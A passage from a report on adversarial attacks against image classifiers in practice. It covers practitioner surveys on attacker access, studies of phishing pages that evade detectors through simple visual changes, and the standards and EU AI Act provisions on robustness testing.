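Whether these dismissals are reasonable depends on how much access outsiders have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about this access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack. They also asked how many inputs, or queries, an outsider could submit. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

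| Queries an outsider may send | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of these systems, and one that needs 100 against about 29%. Reducing the number of queries from 1,000 to 100, a typical research goal, therefore adds only about five percentage points. An attack that needed only a handful of queries would be possible against up to 44%. These percentages measure access only, since nobody attacked the systems to test their resistance.

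The 4.1% also covers only access that a company knowingly gives. Anyone who buys a phone or a drone can try to extract the network from it, and a 2021 study found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. In addition, 48.1% of the respondents took somebody else's model and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can prepare adversarial examples on it without querying the product until the final attempt.

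The survey also roughly indicates which defences practitioners could use. Just over half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, fewer than the 3,072 in a small colour image, and large photographs like those in ImageNet were rare. Exact verifiers work best on small inputs and networks, so proofs may be more practical for models used in ordinary business than for those that process camera images. About 36% of respondents needed answers in real time, which makes randomized smoothing and masks against patches hard to use because both run the network many times for each input.

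### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in a security company's records. The company's product takes pictures of web pages and uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a well-known site to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated the 40 most common targets, and it gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers examined these pages and stopped after 4,600, when they had found 100 that somebody might have designed to evade the classifiers.

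The attackers used simple tricks. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and part of the picture was missing on 20. Some pages had no logo, and a few contained misspellings of words such as "password". The researchers saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, but they could not rule it out.

The researchers' sample probably makes sophisticated attacks look rarer than they are, because it contains only pages that the product could not classify with confidence. A highly effective adversarial example would make the product classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the researchers. They also judged the pages by eye, and a change of a few steps per pixel is hard to see. The study does show that crude changes are enough to cause problems for a commercial image classifier, so criminals have little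 reason to learn harder techniques. An AI manager at the security company Sophos made the same point, asking why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get through.

Attackers who want to experiment may also meet obstacles that research papers leave out. Facebook, for example, screens posts for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier processes the image. Someone who submits hundreds of slightly different images will probably fail the first of these checks, and usually can't tell which check was responsible. Only 20% of 88 attack and defence papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 included experiments on real systems.

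Query limits alone do little to stop a skilled attacker. In a 2021 competition to alter the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two used 320 queries, or 32 per page, relied on their knowledge of how web pages work, and submitted their last entry after 42 days. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished within 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attacker's time and expertise.

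### What self-reports can miss

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) said that someone had got around one of their AI systems, though practitioners can report only the attacks they notice. Only five of the descriptions clearly concerned an attack on machine learning, and three of those involved altered inputs. Two of these were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. The third came from recruitment, where applicants used spam to work out how to do well in a job search.

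This low number is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. A drop in accuracy might reveal an attack that ruined most predictions, but a few altered images would barely change the average accuracy.

Other biases skew the figures in different directions. Respondents may overstate their security because admitting they have none is embarrassing. Some respondents to the 2022 survey came from an online community for users of ART, who presumably know more about attacks than most practitioners. Some respondents also confused the terms. Five of the replies that dismissed adversarial examples referred to training data, which that attack does not alter.

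Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, four saw possible security problems in convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. The researchers also report that respondents with a cybersecurity background worried more about attacks. But they ran six such comparisons, and only a link with privacy experience would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

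### Evidence for aircraft, cars and face recognition

Rules could do more than persuasion to get companies to test classifiers against adversarial inputs. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had taken security courses only because a client or regulator required a certificate, and none of the courses covered attacks on models. If a rule required companies to prove that a classifier resists adversarial inputs, or even to test it seriously, they would have to find people who could do that.

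Aviation has gone furthest in considering proofs. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* in 2023. Their example is a convolutional network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, based on a series of sensor readings. It does not process images. They examined how formal tools could check two kinds of property. Stability means that a small change to the readings can change the estimate only by a limited amount:

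|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ within ε of x.

Monotonicity means that the estimated remaining life must not rise when the readings show more wear. Engineers can specify this property because they know how bearings wear out. They have no comparable formula for what a runway looks like, so the same method gives less assurance for a network that uses camera images. Networks that estimate remaining life also appear in the verification competition, as the benchmark collins-rul-cnn. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that CORA and nnenum attempted in 2025.

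EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for machine learning that assists or works with a human crew. Applicants should show, among other things, that a trained model is stable, and they may use formal methods, tests or other means to do so. The concept paper is not binding, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed provisions. Durand and colleagues could verify a runway classifier on only a few images, which suggests that a strict demand for proof would be hard for vision systems to meet.

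In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in cars. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The carmaker builds an assurance argument, which breaks a claim such as "the car detects pedestrians reliably enough" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The evidence can include an analysis of the training data, test results, simulations and records from the road. A proof could also support one of the claims, but it isn't required. The document is mainly about harm from errors, and carmakers deal with deliberate attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. An adversarial sticker doesn't fit neatly under either, because it is a deliberate attack but doesn't require breaking into the car's systems.

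Face recognition has the clearest test procedure. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, such as holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. A laboratory presents each kind of object to the system many times and reports the share of attempts that the system accepts as genuine. It reports this rate separately for each kind of object, so an average cannot hide a mask that the system always accepts. It also reports the share of genuine users that the system rejects as attackers.

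The standard prescribes how to measure and report these rates but sets no maximum for them, so a customer or certification scheme has to decide what is acceptable. By the rule of three, 150 failed attempts with one kind of mask show with 95% confidence that it works at most 2% of the time, if the attempts are independent. This bound does not apply to masks that the laboratory did not try. The procedure also does not cover injected files, for which European standards bodies published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

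### General standards and the EU AI Act

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1 (2021) describes statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, including how to state a property and the range of inputs for which it should hold. Companies that want to prove such a property can follow the standard, but they don't have to. NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples and describes the drawbacks of each, but it doesn't set a level that a product must reach.

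Anyone who wanted to require a certificate would have to decide which kind, and Cullen and colleagues point out that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes. If a contract required only "certified robustness", a supplier could meet it with a certified radius too small to matter.

The EU's AI Act is the main law that mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their makers must take measures, "where appropriate", against several attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues call "where appropriate" crucial, because only some systems allow the access that an attack requires. They also found no link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access their companies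 gave to outsiders. They take this as a sign that companies do not design access with security in mind, and that regulation is needed.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only partly, or not at all, to many of the vision systems in this field. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the Act's requirements apply to them only through future rules made under those laws. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes identifying people at a distance by their faces, but that category excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the identity check in a banking app.

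*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 also postponed the duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses on the Act's list, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A maker that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was about quality management. Separate standards are to cover robustness and cybersecurity, and these will matter most for classifiers because the Act names kinds of attack but prescribes no test, distance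 ε or minimum accuracy.

None of these documents requires a formal proof that an image classifier resists adversarial inputs. For most uses on the AI Act's list, the maker assesses its own system, without an outside examiner. It must keep a technical file with its test procedures, accuracy and robustness metrics, and signed and dated test reports. It could attack its classifier with a free toolkit, record the results, describe its other safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An authority could later reject that argument, but Article 15 does not explicitly require an adaptive attack. A maker could therefore submit the same kind of evidence that supported many defences that researchers later broke.
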